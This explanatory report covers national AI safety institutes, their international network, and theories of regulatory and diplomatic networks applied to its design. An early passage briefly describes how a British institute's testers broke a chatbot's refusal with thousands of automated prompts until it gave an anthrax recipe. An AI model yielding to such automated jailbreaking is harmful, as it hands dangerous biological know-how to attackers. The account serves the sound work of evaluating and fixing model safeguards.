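# How international networks of national AI safety institutes can organise cooperation

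## What are national AI safety institutes, and how did they form a network?

A national AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain has an AI Security Institute, and the United States has a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In the European Union, the EU AI Office does this work; it is part of the European Commission and also enforces a law. Ten such institutes and equivalent offices have worked together since November 2024, first as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. "The Network" refers to the group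 under either name.

### Why governments set them up, and what they do

National AI safety institutes follow a British model. In April 2023 the UK government created a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year. In an interview for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound consequences for jobs and national security. Sunak argued for a public body because companies should not judge their own work. Governments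 review new drugs and cars for safety, but they had built almost nothing comparable for AI, and many lacked the technical staff to try.

Companies and a few non-profits had begun to test models for dangerous abilities in late 2022 and early 2023, but independent testers struggled to keep up with the industry. Araujo and colleagues argue that a government body would have more leverage when asking for access, because a company that refuses a voluntary request might later face a compulsory one. A government body could also use sensitive information from other agencies.

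The institutes' main work is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves. The New York Times described one such test in May 2026. Four specialists at the British institute asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it declined. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a detailed recipe. The institute shares such findings with the model's developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. Other evaluations measure a model's abilities without testing its safeguards. In one, the institute gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI a 32-step attack on a corporate network and found that they could complete it much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours.

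Alongside evaluation, the institutes do research, write standards and exchange information. The research is mostly practical. For example, the British institute has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Standards range from voluntary guidance, such as an American draft on limiting the misuse of powerful models, to the EU's legally binding rules. The institutes share information with ministers, security agencies, companies and other institutes. Not every institute does all of this. Japan's announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to get research and evaluations from elsewhere through partnerships, so it needs foreign partners to do its job.

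Araujo and colleagues record critics' complaints that the institutes specialise too narrowly, duplicate existing standards bodies, and are too close to the companies they test. The last complaint seems the most serious, because the institutes depend on those companies for access, and the companies decide how much to show. The AI Security Institute says its collaborations with companies give it privileged access to their development approaches, but the New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained. Both accounts may be partly right.

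### Differences in power, money and staff

Most members have no legal power over AI companies. This was typical of the early design of the British, American and Japanese institutes. Araujo and colleagues observe that regulatory powers would have brought heavier procedures and political fights, while a small expert body could hire well and move quickly. The American position has since shifted a little. CAISSI now plays a role in the Trump administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). But the safety pact that the administration asked leading companies to join in September 2026 is voluntary.

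The EU AI Office is the exception because it enforces a law, the AI Act, which is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It has had the powers to enforce the act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to the journalist 高 in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The fines can be up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

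It is debatable whether such an office belongs among the institutes. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), the think tank CFG argued that the AI Office was not really a safety institute. Its scope was far wider, it still had no head of its safety unit or chief scientist more than a hundred days after its launch, and a body that enforces the law may find it harder to win companies' trust. The concern about trust is probably stronger now that the office can impose fines. A company may hesitate to let the British institute examine an unreleased model if the results could reach an office that can penalise it. But the AI Office can now compel access that every other member has to negotiate.

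Resources differ about as much as powers do. The British AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. In October 2026 the British finance ministry added £120 million, announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is the same sum the American institute had for 2024/25, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the United States. CAISSI also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

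Fewer figures are available for the smaller members, and several of those date from the founding announcements. The table lists all ten members, with a dash for each missing figure.

| Member | Institute or office | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million over four years |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years |
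| European Union | EU AI Office | €46.5 million in set-up funding; 36 staff in the evaluation unit |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | – |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | About 23 staff |
| Kenya | Government-mandated office | – |
| Republic of Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | 10–20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff (plans of 2024) |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$10 million a year |
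| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff |
| United States | CAISSI | $10 million a year |

The European staff figure comes from Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) and counts only the people who evaluate models. It still suggests that the member with the strongest legal powers has a much smaller testing team than the British institute, which has none of those powers.

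### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The institutes developed alongside a series of summits. In November 2023, the UK invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit. The governments present signed a declaration that singled out risks from "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. The UK and the United States both announced their institutes that month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

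The next summit, in Seoul, produced a plan to bring a handful of national bodies together as a group. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and said that cooperation "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, monitoring harms and safety incidents, exchanging or jointly building evaluations, and setting up shared technical resources. The leaders also wanted the institutes' methods to be interoperable, so that one country could use another's results.

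The Network began in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024, at a meeting hosted by the US Departments of Commerce and State. The United States became its first chair, as the American standards organisation ANSI reported in *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul in May, were not among the founding members, while Kenya, which had not signed, was. The AI Office represents Germany and Italy indirectly because they belong to the EU. France has its own seat as well as a share in the EU's. Australia could join a year before it announced an institute because the Network also admits offices with a government mandate for AI safety work. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists the same ten members.

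### What the members agreed to

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the network as a forum for technical experts and sets out plans in four areas. On research, the members plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced systems with the scientific community and share the most relevant results. On testing, they plan to work towards common best practices, which may include joint testing exercises (several institutes evaluating the same models to compare methods and results) and sharing results from domestic evaluations. On guidance, they plan to work towards shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test. On inclusion, they plan to share information and tools with countries at all levels of development, so that more of them can take part.

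The text creates no binding duties. Its verbs are "plan", "intend", "aim" and "hope". Each of the four areas is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the whole programme applies only in line with each member's own mandate. A member could therefore withhold an alarming test result without breaking a commitment.

The statement also has no voting rule or other procedure for reaching decisions, so it is unclear whether common guidance needs the consent of all ten members or only of those who want to use it. It includes no budget or request for contributions. According to ANSI, governments and other organisations pledged more than $11 million around the San Francisco meeting, but this was for research, and $3.8 million of it was American development aid for work in partner countries. There is no secretariat, meaning no permanent staff to prepare meetings, keep records and follow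 up on unfinished work. The statement does not mention the role of chair, which the United States took on at the same meeting, and it has no procedure for members to join or leave.

The mission statement also omits one of the possible steps the leaders listed in Seoul, which was to monitor AI harms and safety incidents. Members can still tell one another about incidents, but the statement does not mention them or make sharing them part of the network's work.

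The loose agreement let the institutes launch the Network just six months after the Seoul Statement, with no treaty for parliaments to ratify and no dispute over who pays. It also suited the members. World leaders had agreed the text in Seoul, but the heads of technical bodies met in San Francisco to launch the Network, and most of those bodies cannot bind a company at home, let alone a government. The drawback is that all cooperation depends on members choosing to do it.

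### Members, ties and hubs

A *member* is an institute or office that belongs to the Network. A *tie* is a lasting working link between two members, such as an agreement to test models together or a settled practice of passing on results. Ten members make 45 possible pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), but membership alone does not create a tie between any two of them. Some ties are older than the Network. Araujo and colleagues noted in October 2024 that there were already many bilateral agreements, mainly among the EU, the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan.

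A *hub* is a member that connects many of the others. Suppose one institute had a tie to each of the other nine, and no other ties existed. Those nine ties would connect the whole group, and a finding from Kenya could reach Korea in two steps. If the hub withdrew, the remaining nine would have no ties left. Real networks usually fall between this arrangement and the full set of 45 ties.

On present evidence, the British institute is the most likely hub. It has the largest published budget in the group and tests leading models before release. In April 2026, it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The New York Times. In 2024, CFG predicted that it would remain the leader among the institutes. But no document designates a hub. A member becomes one when the others find it useful to work through it,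 and it can lose that position if they no longer do.

Any design for the Network has to settle three matters. *Membership* is who belongs and on what terms, which is still an open question because India and China have similar bodies but neither is a member. *Mandate* is what the members have authorised the Network to do, which at present is a list of plans qualified by "where appropriate". *Durability* is the Network's ability to keep working when governments, budgets and priorities change at home. Such changes have been frequent. Since the San Francisco meeting, the British institute has changed its name and its parent department once each, and the American institute has changed its name twice.

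## How do networks of government agencies differ from diplomatic networks?

Scholars use the word "network" for two kinds of international tie. A regulatory, or transgovernmental, network consists of lasting direct ties between agencies that do the same domestic job, such as supervising banks, in different countries. A diplomatic network is the pattern of official ties between states, such as embassies, alliances and shared memberships. The Network looks like a regulatory network because its members are technical offices that do similar work. But national leaders and foreign ministries had a large part in creating it, and most of its members have no regulatory power.

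### Agencies that deal directly with each other

*Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (Keohane and Nye, 1974) questioned the long-held assumption among students of world politics that states act as units, each with a single foreign policy. It drew attention to direct dealings between parts of different governments that cabinets and chief executives do not control or closely guide. Under this definition, officials need some freedom in what they discuss and agree, so two agriculture ministries that exchange letters on their leaders' instructions do not qualify.

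Keohane and Nye found that personal contacts among officials and conflicts between departments of the same government create the conditions for such freedom. A department that is losing an argument at home may find an ally in its counterpart abroad. This can help smaller states. In two of Keohane and Nye's cases, one with Canada about the weather bureau and one with Spain about military bases, the US government was divided while the smaller state had a fairly unified policy.

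Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, built a theory of world order on similar observations. Slaughter (1997) argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the state was separating into courts, regulators, executives and legislatures rather than disappearing, and that each of these was forming ties with its counterparts abroad. Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, described the result as a "disaggregated" order, in which the main actors are government institutions rather than unitary states. Most ties in this order are horizontal, between officials of the same kind in different countries. Fewer are vertical, between national officials and a supranational body such as a European court.

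According to Slaughter, these networks make national rules more alike, help governments comply with international agreements and improve cooperation on regulation and justice. They do this through fairly ordinary contact between officials. She quotes Joel Klein, a former head of antitrust enforcement in the US Justice Department, who valued a workshop because frontline enforcers could meet and try to solve common practical problems. Officials who know each other can copy methods that work and call one another when a case crosses a border. Slaughter hoped this could grow into a "genuine global rule of law without centralized global institutions".

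The best-known networks of government agencies are in economic regulation. Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, explains that governments never agreed to create global authorities for banking, securities or competition, so national regulators built informal networks to exchange ideas, coordinate enforcement and negotiate common standards. These networks include the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) and the International Competition Network.

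Governments can also use these ties to respond to emergencies. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary contacted their foreign counterparts to coordinate an interest rate cut, according to Carnegie's *Governing Global Economy Through Government Networks* (2000). President Clinton did not rely on the State Department's usual channels. The case fits Keohane and Nye's definition only loosely, because a president who chooses to work through his financial officials is guiding them to some extent. Agencies' freedom from their leaders is probably a matter of degree.

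### How researchers study ties between states

Research on diplomatic networks usually takes the state as its unit of analysis and examines how a state's position among other states affects what it does. *Network Analysis for International Relations* (Hafner-Burton, Kahler and Montgomery, 2009) sets out the method. It defines a network as any set of ties between any set of nodes, which can be people, organisations or states. Ties can be strong or weak, mutual or one-sided, friendly or hostile. Network analysis treats nodes as dependent on each other, so what happens between two states depends partly on their ties to others.

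Their worked example has five states and seven invented international organisations. A grid with a row for each state and a column for each organisation records membership as 1 and non-membership as 0. Multiplying this grid by its transpose (the same grid with rows and columns swapped) gives the number of organisations each pair of states shares, because the calculation adds 1 for every organisation to which both belong. The United States and France share four organisations, France and China share two, and the United States and China share one. China also shares one with Iran and one with North Korea. No other pair shares any.

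Several measures show how central a state is. *Degree* is the sum of the strengths of its ties. *Closeness* is the number of other states divided by the total number of steps to reach them all, so a state with a direct tie to every other scores 1. *Betweenness* is the number of shortest paths between other states that run through it.

| State | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
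| France | 6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| United States | 5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| China | 5 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Iran | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| North Korea | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |

France has the highest degree, but Iran and North Korea can reach the others, and each other, only through China. Hafner-Burton and colleagues connect these positions with different kinds of power. France's strong ties give it access to information and resources, while China has leverage as a broker. A state at the edge can also have power if it can credibly threaten to leave, which is easier for Iran in this example because it depends less on China than North Korea does. These kinds of power don't follow directly from military or economic size. In the network of preferential trade agreements, the United States was only a middling power and ranked below European states.

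The results depend heavily on which ties a researcher counts. Records of shared memberships in international organisations run from 1816 to 2000, but two states can belong to the same organisation and have little to do with each other. Hafner-Burton and colleagues contrast meetings of the G8's heads of state with meetings of mid-level officials in the African Groundnut Council. They prefer direct ties, such as diplomatic missions. One government chooses to send a mission to another, which may or may not send one back, and the envoy's rank shows how strong the tie is.

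Correlates of War's *Diplomatic Exchange (v2006.1)* (2006), a data set from a long-running academic project on states and conflict, records diplomatic missions from 1817 to 2005, mostly at five-year intervals. It distinguishes between chargés d'affaires, ministers and ambassadors. Moyer, Turner and Meisel (2021), in *What are the drivers of diplomacy?*, added annual data, coded from a yearbook, on 18,317 pairs of countries from 1960 to 2013.

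Governments cannot afford to open diplomatic missions everywhere, and they do not know in advance what they will gain or risk by recognising a particular regime. Kinne (2014) argued in *Dependent Diplomacy* that they therefore watch what other states do. A government tends to send missions to countries that already host missions from its own diplomatic partners, which strengthens the signal and lowers the political risk. It also tends to send them to countries that host many missions, because these are good places to gather information.

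To test this, Kinne used a stochastic actor-oriented model, according to the article's replication record (2014). Such a model simulates a network's history as a series of small decisions, in each of which one state can open a mission, close one or change nothing. The probability of each choice depends on the network that would result. The researcher adjusts the weight of each influence, such as the presence of a state's partners in a capital, until the simulated networks resemble the real ones. Standard statistical methods would treat each pair of countries as independent, which would rule out Kinne's hypothesis by assumption. Kinne found that other states' choices were among the strongest and most consistent explanations of diplomatic recognition.

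*Where you sit matters* (Choi, 2021) found that states also take cues from others when deciding whether to break off diplomatic relations. Choi also found that states in a broker position were more likely to start militarised disputes between 1817 and 2001, and that the effect was nearly twice that of military capability. This is a pattern in historical data, and the cause could partly run the other way if ambitious states build diplomatic ties first. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more ties always make a state more peaceful.

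### Networks as actors and networks as structures

The two literatures also mean different things by a network. Slaughter mostly treats networks as *actors*, groups that do things together, such as agreeing a standard. Kinne studies a network as a *structure*, a pattern of ties that nobody designed and that has no common purpose. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite the sociologists Joel Podolny and Karen Page, who use the first sense. They define a network organisation as a set of actors who have repeated exchanges with one another but no legitimate authority to settle their disputes. The AI safety institutes meet that definition because their agreement gives nobody such authority.

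A researcher could study the Network both as an actor, by asking what it has published, and as a structure, by asking which institutes work together. Membership records would not help with the second question, because they would show all ten members as equally central. The researcher would have to count joint tests, staff exchanges or shared results. Hafner-Burton and colleagues complained in 2009 that scholars had seldom measured transgovernmental networks in this way, and that many simply assumed the networks were flat, fast and flexible.

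### The two kinds compared

The table sets out the typical case of each kind. Real arrangements often mix the two.

| | Regulatory network | Diplomatic network |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Agencies with similar domestic jobs | States, through leaders, foreign ministries and embassies |
| What passes along the ties | Methods, evidence in cases, draft standards | Political intelligence, recognition, signals of approval |
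| Legal form | Informal understandings and non-binding standards | Formal recognition, and often treaties |
| Source of authority | Each agency's powers in domestic law | The authority to speak for the state |
| Speed | Often quick to agree, slower to apply at home | Slow for treaties, quick for signals such as recalling an ambassador |
| Accountability | Officials answer to ministers, legislatures and courts at home | Governments answer to legislatures and voters, and many treaties need ratification |
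| If a member defects | Others can criticise it, stop sharing or exclude it | Others can also retaliate in unrelated areas |

Much of the difference between the two kinds of network comes from their members' source of authority. A banking supervisor can promise only what domestic law allows but may be able to carry out the promise personally, whereas a diplomat can promise much more, on trade or defence for example, but has to rely on other parts of government to keep the promise. Supervisors can make informal agreements quickly because they can skip ratification, but a supervisor who later breaks one has broken no law.

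Diplomats can also strike a wider range of bargains than regulators can. Suppose a new standard would help French companies and hurt Japanese ones. Diplomats could compensate Japan with a concession on something else, but two regulators with the same narrow job usually have nothing else to offer. Regulators also have fewer ways to punish a defector. A foreign ministry can respond to a broken promise with sanctions or by withdrawing its ambassador, and Kinne's and Choi's findings suggest that other states may follow. A regulator can stop cooperating with the defector, but this may hurt its own work just as much.

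### The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision

The Basel Committee is a good test of these differences because it has existed for half a century and its standards affect a great deal of money. In June 1974, German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank, in the middle of the international trading day. Banks abroad had already paid it German marks and did not receive the dollars it owed in exchange. At the end of that year, the central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich industrial countries, set up the Basel Committee, whose members are banking supervisors. It meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which also hosts its secretariat. It decides by consensus, and its decisions have no legal force.

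In 1988 the committee agreed its first accord on bank capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. Capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The accord called for internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, with riskier assets counting for more. A bank with $100 million each in company loans (weighted at 100%), home mortgages (50%) and rich-country government bonds (0%) would have risk-weighted assets of $150 million and need $12 million in capital.

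No treaty required supervisors to follow the accord, but they turned it into national rules, in many cases under powers they already had. Summarising his article for the law blog Opinio Juris (2009), Verdier credits the accord with raising capital levels worldwide in the early 1990s. Over time, however, banks persuaded their national regulators to apply it more loosely, and the committee could do almost nothing about it.

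The committee's second accord, Basel II, followed in 2004 and tied capital requirements more closely to banks' own risk management. Verdier argues that banking interests essentially drove this reform. Lall (2009) also blames regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over its regulators, and calls Basel II an underlying cause of the financial crisis. The claim about capture seems stronger than the claim about the crisis, because Basel II had only just come into force in Europe when the crisis began, and American banks were not yet using it.

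Banking supervisors kept the Basel Committee's membership fairly closed for 35 years and widened it only when heads of government got involved during the financial crisis. In November 2008, the leaders of the G20, which includes large emerging economies, asked the bodies that set financial standards to review their membership. During 2009 the Committee grew from 13 to 27 jurisdictions, admitting Brazil, China, India and others.

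Since 2012 the committee has also checked compliance more systematically. Supervisors from other members compare a jurisdiction's rules with the standard and give one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and the committee publishes the result. In 2014 the reviewers graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, but the EU faced no penalty. Peer review makes it harder to weaken a standard quietly, but a large member willing to accept some embarrassment can still weaken it openly.

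### Verdier's critique and Zaring's defence

Verdier uses the Basel Committee, IOSCO and the International Competition Network to argue that Slaughter's theory is too optimistic. As he explains in his summary, regulators depend on legislatures, courts and interest groups at home, which keep them from pursuing the best policy for the world. Common standards have winners and losers, so negotiations between regulators are as political as any others. Since regulators cannot trade concessions across subjects, they tend to weaken the standard or adopt the one that powerful states prefer. Domestic pressure continues after the agreement, and members start to defect. If the network can neither monitor nor enforce its standards, the standards then break down.

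He makes an exception for coordination problems, where everyone gains from acting in the same way. Regulators in developed markets have worked together well against securities fraud, and antitrust authorities have reduced delays and inconsistencies in reviewing international mergers. Cooperation with offshore financial centres has been much harder. Many of them attract business because their rules are looser and less transparent, so stricter cooperation would cost them money. Powerful countries have put pressure on them through other bodies, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

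David Zaring, another legal scholar, defended networks in a reply on Opinio Juris (2009). He mainly objects that Verdier measures them against perfection. States also violate treaties, and Zaring thinks that large formal institutions such as the United Nations are often slow and inactive because they have so many members. He also does not see coordination as a minor achievement, since most contracts also exist because both sides benefit. He adds that few supporters of networks expect them to replace states, and that the legal scholar Kal Raustiala had described them as a complement to treaties.

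Zaring, who gave networks "two cheers, rather than three", also conceded that the Basel Committee and other financial networks did very little in response to the financial crisis, and that the G20's political leaders took over.

In his response to Zaring (2009), Verdier accepted that it is very hard to measure whether networks fail more often than other institutions. He thought it was better to ask which institution suits which problem. In his view, regulatory networks suit coordination, but conflicts over who pays and over enforcement need more formal and rigid arrangements that limit states' freedom. He worried that enthusiasm for networks hides the need to give up this freedom. He also suggested a middle way, in which countries with similar levels of regulation recognise each other's rules and keep reviewing whether they are still good enough.

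Verdier's narrower claim seems right, and Zaring disputes little of it, but the evidence is thin. Verdier chose three networks that other scholars regarded as successes, so their failures support his claim more strongly but are little evidence of how common failure is. Verdier (2013) later noted that results are uneven even within finance, where networks had detailed capital rules for years but made almost no progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies. Scholars also measure success differently. Zaring (2009) points out in *What Makes Networks Effective* that they variously look at power, control and effectiveness, and he tries to reduce the problem by comparing several networks that one American agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, had joined. The Basel Committee's later peer reviews also weaken one part of Verdier's case, because they show that a regulatory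 network can develop ways to monitor its members, although it still cannot compel them.

### Do regulatory networks escape democratic control?

Another objection is that these networks let officials make policy out of the public's sight. Unelected specialists agree on a standard abroad, often in private, and then bring it home as a settled technical matter. A legislature that would have debated a treaty may never vote on the standard.

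Slaughter calls the charge that these networks are unaccountable "frequent and easy" and asks to whom the officials should be accountable. Most members are national officials, who remain responsible to their own public for what they do abroad as well as at home. But she accepts that this answer is incomplete, because the networks together form a system of global governance that must somehow be accountable to the global community too.

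Her second point matters most for countries outside the club. *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery*, a study of decisions about Basel II in more than ninety jurisdictions outside the core of the financial system, found that regulators' choices depended on the choices of foreign regulators they had ties to. These ties came from banks' cross-border business, professional networks and competition for capital. Regulators can therefore come under pressure to adopt a standard they had no part in writing, and making American or German regulators more accountable to their own voters would not solve that problem.

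The democratic objection is also in tension with Verdier's. If regulators were free of domestic control, they could ignore their own banks and agree strict global rules. Verdier thinks they fail to do so because domestic control is too tight. Regulatory capture may reconcile the two objections, since an official can be very responsive to a well-organised industry but barely responsive to the public. In that case, publishing what officials discuss and which companies they consult would help, whereas more political supervision might only give the industry another way to influence them.

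### How far is the Network a regulatory network?

The Network has the membership and working methods of a regulatory network, but most of its members lack the domestic authority that makes most such networks effective. A bank supervisor on the Basel Committee can turn a common standard into a rule for banks. If the Network's ten members agreed on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, only the EU AI Office could make a company comply.

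In his response to Zaring, Verdier says Slaughter's case for networks rests on regulators' ability to implement standards through their existing legal authority. Most AI safety institutes lack regulatory powers, so that part of the case does not apply to them, though they can still benefit from shared learning. Verdier's own critique does not automatically apply to them either, because he deliberately left out expert networks whose members are not mainly national regulators, and he expected the argument to work differently for those networks. Institutes without regulatory powers have less to defect from, and companies have less reason to lobby them. The institutes may also find it easier to be frank with each other.

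Political leaders have also been more involved in the Network than Keohane and Nye's definition would suggest. Heads of government agreed on its outline in Seoul, and the American secretaries of commerce and state jointly announced its first meeting. Araujo and colleagues expected Singapore's institute and the EU AI Office to attend that meeting as representatives of their jurisdictions, which is closer to a diplomat's role than a specialist's. Some earlier ties between pairs of institutes were more technical, such as the technical dialogue that the American institute and the EU AI Office held in July 2024.

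*Starting and Stopping Points*, a comment on the work of the legal scholar Stavros Gadinis, explains that he divides transnational regulatory networks by whether their participants are private companies, national regulators or executive branch officials. Most of the institutes are closest to the executive group. The American institute is part of the Department of Commerce, and the British one is also in a government department. Neither is as protected from ministers as many central banks are. An institute close to ministers can get their attention quickly when it finds something alarming, but a new government can also easily redirect its work.

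The institutes' interests coincide on some tasks and conflict on others. All ten gain if they can compare test results, even if they disagree about what to do with them, and regulatory networks handle this kind of coordination problem well. But if the institutes jointly judged a model too dangerous to release, the country whose company built it, often the United States, would bear most of the loss, while every member would share in the added safety. An American institute would then face the kind of domestic pressure that Verdier describes, and technical experts from other countries could not offer trade concessions or security guarantees in return. Agreement on such a judgement would probably have to come from governments.

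Comparisons between AI and older fields can also mislead if they treat an institution as a single model to copy. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which collects case studies of bodies for aviation, nuclear energy, climate science and finance, concludes that choosing an analogy matters less than identifying the functions AI governance needs. Microsoft sells AI products and so has a stake in their regulation, but the advice seems sound. The Basel Committee is a reasonable guide to how the institutes might agree on common methods and review each other's work, but not to how they should respond to an emergency, when the committee itself had little to offer.

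## What are resilience, task and scale networks?

The Basel Committee's record suggests that a network built for one kind of work may be poorly suited to another. *The Chessboard and the Web* (Slaughter, 2017) sorts networks by purpose. A resilience network helps its members withstand shocks and recover from them. A task network carries out a defined piece of work. A scale network spreads something that works to many more places. Slaughter's earlier work on regulatory networks mostly described ties officials had already formed, whereas this book is about designing them.

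Anne-Marie Slaughter's *The Chessboard and the Web* contrasts two pictures of world politics. One is a chessboard on which states compete and bargain, and the other is a web of ties across borders between people and organisations of every kind. Problems in the web arise from too many connections, too few, or the wrong ones. Slaughter thinks policymakers need both pictures but have tools only for the chessboard. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling gave them a small set of games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, that helped them recognise what kind of conflict they were in. She argues that nobody has done the same for connections, and that officials who want to involve people and organisations outside government usually do no more than hold a conference.

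### What different patterns cost ten members

The book takes its basic patterns from Paul Baran, who worked at the RAND Corporation in 1964 on a communications system that could survive a nuclear attack. In a *star*, every tie runs to one centre. In a *decentralised* network, several local hubs each serve a cluster of members and have ties to one another. In a *mesh*, members have ties to several neighbours and there is no centre to destroy. Slaughter adds a *core-periphery* pattern, in which the members of a small core all have ties to one another and the other members surround them.

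A network of ten members is large enough to show the differences. The distance between two members is the number of ties on the shortest route between them. In a full mesh, all 45 pairs have a direct tie, so the average distance is 1.

In a star network of 10 members, 9 ties connect the hub directly to every other member. The remaining 36 pairs are two steps apart, through the hub. The average distance is therefore (9 × 1 + 36 × 2) ÷ 45 = 81 ÷ 45 = 1.8.

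If three core members all have ties to each other, and each of the other seven members has ties to two of them, the network has 3 + 14 = 17 ties. The other 28 pairs are all two steps apart. In seven of these pairs, an outer member has no tie to one core member but can reach it through another core member. The remaining 21 are pairs of outer members, which share at least one contact because each has ties to two of the three core members. The average distance is (17 × 1 + 28 × 2) ÷ 45 = 73 ÷ 45, or about 1.62.

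To compare the effort, suppose that each tie takes two days of staff time a month from each of the two members it joins.

| Pattern | Ties | Average distance | Staff days a month for each member | Staff days in total | If the best-connected member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tied to all | 45 | 1 | 18 | 180 | The other nine keep all their ties to each other |
| Star | 9 | 1.8 | 18 for the hub, 2 for the others | 36 | The other nine are isolated |
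| Core of three | 17 | about 1.62 | 12–14 in the core, 4 outside it | 68 | The other nine stay connected |

Eighteen days is nearly a full-time post, which is a lot for an institute as small as Japan's. A star takes very little staff time for everyone except the hub. The core pattern takes almost twice as much staff time in total as the star and shortens the average distance by only 0.18, so speed is a poor reason to choose it. Its eight extra ties protect the network against a departure.

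That protection has limits. Suppose the core members are A, B and C, and three outer members have ties to A and B, two to A and C, and two to B and C. If A leaves, B and C are still tied to each other, and every outer member is still tied to at least one of them. But six pairs are now three steps apart, and the average distance rises to 68 ÷ 36, or about 1.89. If B leaves as well, the three outer members that had ties only to A and B lose all their ties.

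More ties do not always make a network safer. CREST's *Social networks and resilience* notes that when a virus is spreading, a network that breaks up easily may protect more of its members than one that stays whole. It also criticises the common method of testing a network by removing members at random, because attacks on social networks are often targeted. An opponent attacking the ten-member star would remove the hub every time, while random removal would do so only one time in ten.

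### Resilience networks

Slaughter draws on the study of natural systems to describe what a resilience network needs. The network's members should be diverse, so that one threat does not hit them all equally. It should consist of partly separate modules, so that damage to one need not spread to the others. It also needs some redundancy, so that one part can take over from another.

*Defence* networks protect against attacks and epidemics, and Slaughter argues that they need a mesh. Large teaching hospitals work well in normal times because rare and difficult cases from a wide area go there. But when a disease such as Ebola arrives, the same flow of patients spreads the infection. Slaughter therefore proposes a parallel system of isolated clinics for infectious diseases, which could stand by until an outbreak. She accepts that this may look impossibly expensive.

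*Response* networks deal with the first hours and days of a disaster, when people mostly need information. She proposes a hierarchy of modules, because a mesh would leave nobody with the whole picture and a simple star would overload its centre. The members of each local group are connected to one another and to a local centre, which passes information to a main centre. Anyone with a phone can act as a scout. Other people combine the reports and check them against each other, and experienced curators then decide what to tell rescuers, families and the public.

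Something like this formed after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. The US State Department worked with telephone companies to set up a four-digit number for distress messages. Coders fed the texts into Ushahidi, a mapping platform first built to track fraud and violence after Kenya's 2007 election, and volunteers at Tufts University mapped them. The coordinates went to UN responders, the US Coast Guard and, through a personal contact at Tufts, the Marine Corps. Slaughter concludes that planners should build such links in advance, which seems right because so much of this response depended on chance personal connections.

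*Stabilisation* networks help with recovery and make the next crisis less likely. They consist of "pods", small groups of peers who meet often enough to care about each other's opinions. She imagines a Ukrainian finance minister in a pod with about ten EU counterparts. They would meet two or three times a year, and a paid leader would keep them in touch between meetings.

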